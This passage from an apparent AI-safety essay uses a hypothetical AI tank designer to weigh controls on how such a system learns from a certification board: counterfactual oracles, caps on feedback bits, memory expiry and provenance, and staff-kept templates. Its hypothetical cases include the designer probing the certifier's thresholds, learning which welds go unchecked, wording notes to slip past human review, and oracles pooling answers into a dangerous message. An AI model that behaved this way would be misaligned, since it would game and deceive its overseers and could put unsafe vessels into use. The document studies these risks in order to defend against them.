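The what-if questions draw on older work about oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Occasionally, at random, the set-up hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the true result and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

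*R* = *I* · *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true result and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a scoring rule such as −(*F* − *o*)², which gives the best expected score for an honest estimate. An oracle that persuades or misleads a reader gains nothing, because the answers with readers never earn anything.

The answers are also predictions of what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 with no forecast, the ideal oracle forecasts 6, and the company makes 7.8 once the forecast is published. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts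 but not on the published ones.

The vessel designer would make a similar error about review times. If the secretary takes 10 days with no forecast to plan around, the oracle would predict 10 days, even if the review takes 15 once the secretary sees that forecast. The system would also learn slowly. If the firm hid one forecast in 20, the system would learn from only 25 of the firm's 500 submissions a year.

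The method suits forecasts better than designs, because a certifier can't approve a drawing that nobody is allowed to see. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking the oracle whether a medical treatment works, which is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. For tanks, an automated workshop could occasionally build a design and test it until it bursts, without showing it to the board. The designer's rewards would then depend on the strength of the metal and not on approval, but the firm would pay for tanks it couldn't sell. If the firm used the method for questions about the board, it would train a good predictor of the board, though one that isn't rewarded for influencing the board.

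*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world the system imagines when it plans, so the firm wouldn't have to hide any real answers. But the system would depend on its own model of what happens when nobody reads its answers, which brings back the difficulty with what-if questions.

### Giving the system less feedback

A firm may want its designer to learn from the board, but only a little. It can then limit how much information each decision carries. With 500 submissions a year and 90% of them approved, the verdicts carry at most about 235 bits on average, since the entropy of each is 0.469 bits. If each decision could arrive on any of 32 days with equal probability, its exact date would add up to 5 bits, or 2,500 a year. These are the limits for several kinds of feedback:

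| What the designer receives | Most it can learn in a year |
|---|---|
| Number of approvals each month | about 36 bits |
| Verdict on each design | about 235 bits |
| Verdicts, plus one of eight standard reasons for each refusal | about 385 bits |
| Verdicts, plus the exact day of each decision | about 2,735 bits |

Removing the dates cuts the last figure by more than nine-tenths, and an engineering system loses very little useful information, because the date of a decision is rarely relevant to the tank. Monthly totals leave out much more that it needs, since a designer that learns only that 38 of its 42 tanks passed doesn't know which four to change. A short list of standard reasons may be a good compromise, because it helps the designer correct faults while leaving out most of what a free-text letter could contain.

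These limits cap the amount of information a system can accumulate, not the harm that information could do. Identifying one number among 100 possibilities, such as the certifier's minimum margin or the purchasing office's signature limit, takes 6.64 bits. A year's verdicts could in principle identify 35 such numbers, and even the monthly totals could identify five. Learning whether the board ever checks the nozzle welds takes only one bit, but it could do more damage than learning 2,000 bits about the members' holidays.

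Small amounts of information can also add up. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can answer only from a list of messages that people believe to be safe. They warn against splitting a question with 1,024 possible answers between two of these oracles, so that each supplies 5 of the 10 bits. Every 5-bit message may be safe alone, but the oracles could combine theirs into a dangerous 10-bit message if they are rewarded only after both have answered. The feedback that systems receive accumulates too. If 200 copies of the vessel designer each received a year's verdicts and pooled them, they would have up to 47,000 bits.

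A limit on output could work alongside a limit on feedback. If the designer had to choose from 1,024 standard vessels, each submission would carry at most 10 bits of information. The designer could still probe for a threshold, but it could not use a long stress report to persuade a reviewer. The firm would have to give up custom designs.

### Narrower memory

Most firms will probably want a system that remembers more than this, so they will need to control what it remembers and for how long. One option is a separate store for each customer. Suppose the firm's 500 designs a year come equally from ten customers, so that each store receives 50 decisions a year. A system needs 59 decisions to estimate the certifier's minimum from ordinary work, which would take about six weeks with a shared store and about 14 months with a separate one. Separate stores therefore delay the estimate by about a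 year but don't prevent it, because every customer's tanks go to the same certifier. If the records also expire after a year, no store ever reaches 59, and the system can't make the estimate from ordinary work. A system that chooses its submissions still could, because it needs only seven decisions.

Expiry fails if the system rewrites its notes, because a lesson from March that reappears in a December summary looks nine months newer than the evidence for it. The content of a deleted note can also remain in summaries, search indexes and stored procedures. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark by Jung and colleagues (2026) that tests whether a change to one memory reaches the others that depend on it. Memory systems scored 3% on one of its tasks and 1% on another.

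Recording where each lesson came from makes expiry and deletion more reliable, because the software can remove a lesson along with its evidence. It also helps reveal lessons about an institution that are stored as technical facts. For example, an AI designer that lowers its figure for the strength of steel to get thicker walls has stored the board's preference without mentioning the board. If the entry lists its origin as 12 refused drawings and no tensile test, an engineer can see that the figure came from the board's decisions and not from testing the steel. Ding and colleagues describe work by Kwon (2026) in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source did worse than an empty one, because nothing could correct the conclusion.

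Researchers have studied such controls much less than they have studied remembering. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the stages and properties of memory that they deal with:

| Subject | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 | 62% |
| Writing them | 200 | 46% |
| Where they came from | 153 | 35% |
| Auditing their use | 88 | 20% |
| What permits them to affect an action | 72 | 17% |
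| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Undoing their effects | 27 | 6% |

The survey doesn't cover every work, and a work can count under several headings. But Ding and colleagues searched especially hard for work on control, so the low figures are more likely to be too high than too low. None of the works reported how often a system recovered after its memory was corrupted, or what resources recovery took. However, the share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or undoing rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026.

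The neglect may be partly reasonable, because many assistants remember only small preferences, and overwriting a wrong one is easier than building software that reverses its effects. Ding and colleagues accept this for disposable memories but not for lasting ones with serious consequences, and a rule that shapes hundreds of steel tanks is plainly the second kind. Undoing can also cause new damage, because an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat an action it has already taken. An agent that designs vessels, for example, could order the same steel plate twice.

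Human review is the most flexible control, since a person can allow "truck-mounted tanks need thicker walls" and reject "nobody looks at the nozzle welds". But it is slow. At ten minutes per proposed lesson, reviewing one lesson from each of 500 submissions a year would take about 83 hours. For 200 copies of the system, it would take nearly 17,000 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. The reviewer's decisions also give the system feedback. If it keeps a record of which notes passed, it could learn to write "use 9-millimetre walls" without mentioning the board, just as it learned what to put in its drawings.

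### Leaving the institution to people

A firm could instead have its staff handle all dealings with the board. The designer would receive a physical specification and return a drawing, and a submissions team would add the extra steel, write the reports and read the refusals. Drexler's engineering architecture has a suitable division, in which one group of components talks with users and turns their requests into a formal, essentially physical description, and another group uses that description to do the engineering. This arrangement takes staff time, and the firm loses some of the team's knowledge whenever somebody leaves.

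The team's knowledge can still reach the designer through its instructions. Suppose the board refuses an 8-millimetre wall on a truck-mounted tank, and an engineer adds "minimum wall 9 mm if truck-mounted" to the template for future jobs. The next morning the designer, restarted with no memory of the refusal, draws a 9-millimetre wall. After a year of such edits, the firm's approval rate may have risen as much as if the designer had kept notes. By then the designer and its template together hold a good deal of knowledge about the board, although the designer itself has learned nothing.

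This channel can also defeat the stricter designs. A limit of 235 bits a year on feedback has little effect if staff write a new paragraph after each of 50 refusals. A restriction to physical quantities would remove the board's name and its reasons but still let "9 mm" through. The saved checkpoint lasts only until the developers replace it, and they may train its successor on drawings that staff had already corrected for the board.

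Staff can also reproduce the drift towards designs that merely pass. If they keep templates whose designs the board approves and rewrite the others, they will keep templates that lead to design B more often than those that lead to design A, even if nobody knows that B fails four times as often. An engineer who changes a few words after the board refuses a design may not notice that the new wording also led the designer to a cheaper weld.

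Relying on people to remember lessons has some advantages. They may have heard about the tank that cracked last winter, so they can tell a safety rule from a habit. They can decide not to pass on a lesson about what the board overlooks, and the firm can hold them responsible if they do. To use these advantages, the firm would have to treat the template as part of the system's memory and record a date, an author and a reason for every edit.

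The firm could also measure how much the staff's edits to the template affect approval. It would give the same jobs to two freshly restarted designers, one with the original template and one with the current version, and ask engineers who know the board's rule to judge the drawings. Any difference in approval rates would come from the edits. To find out how much of that difference came from better engineering, the firm could send both sets of drawings for burst tests and weld inspections.
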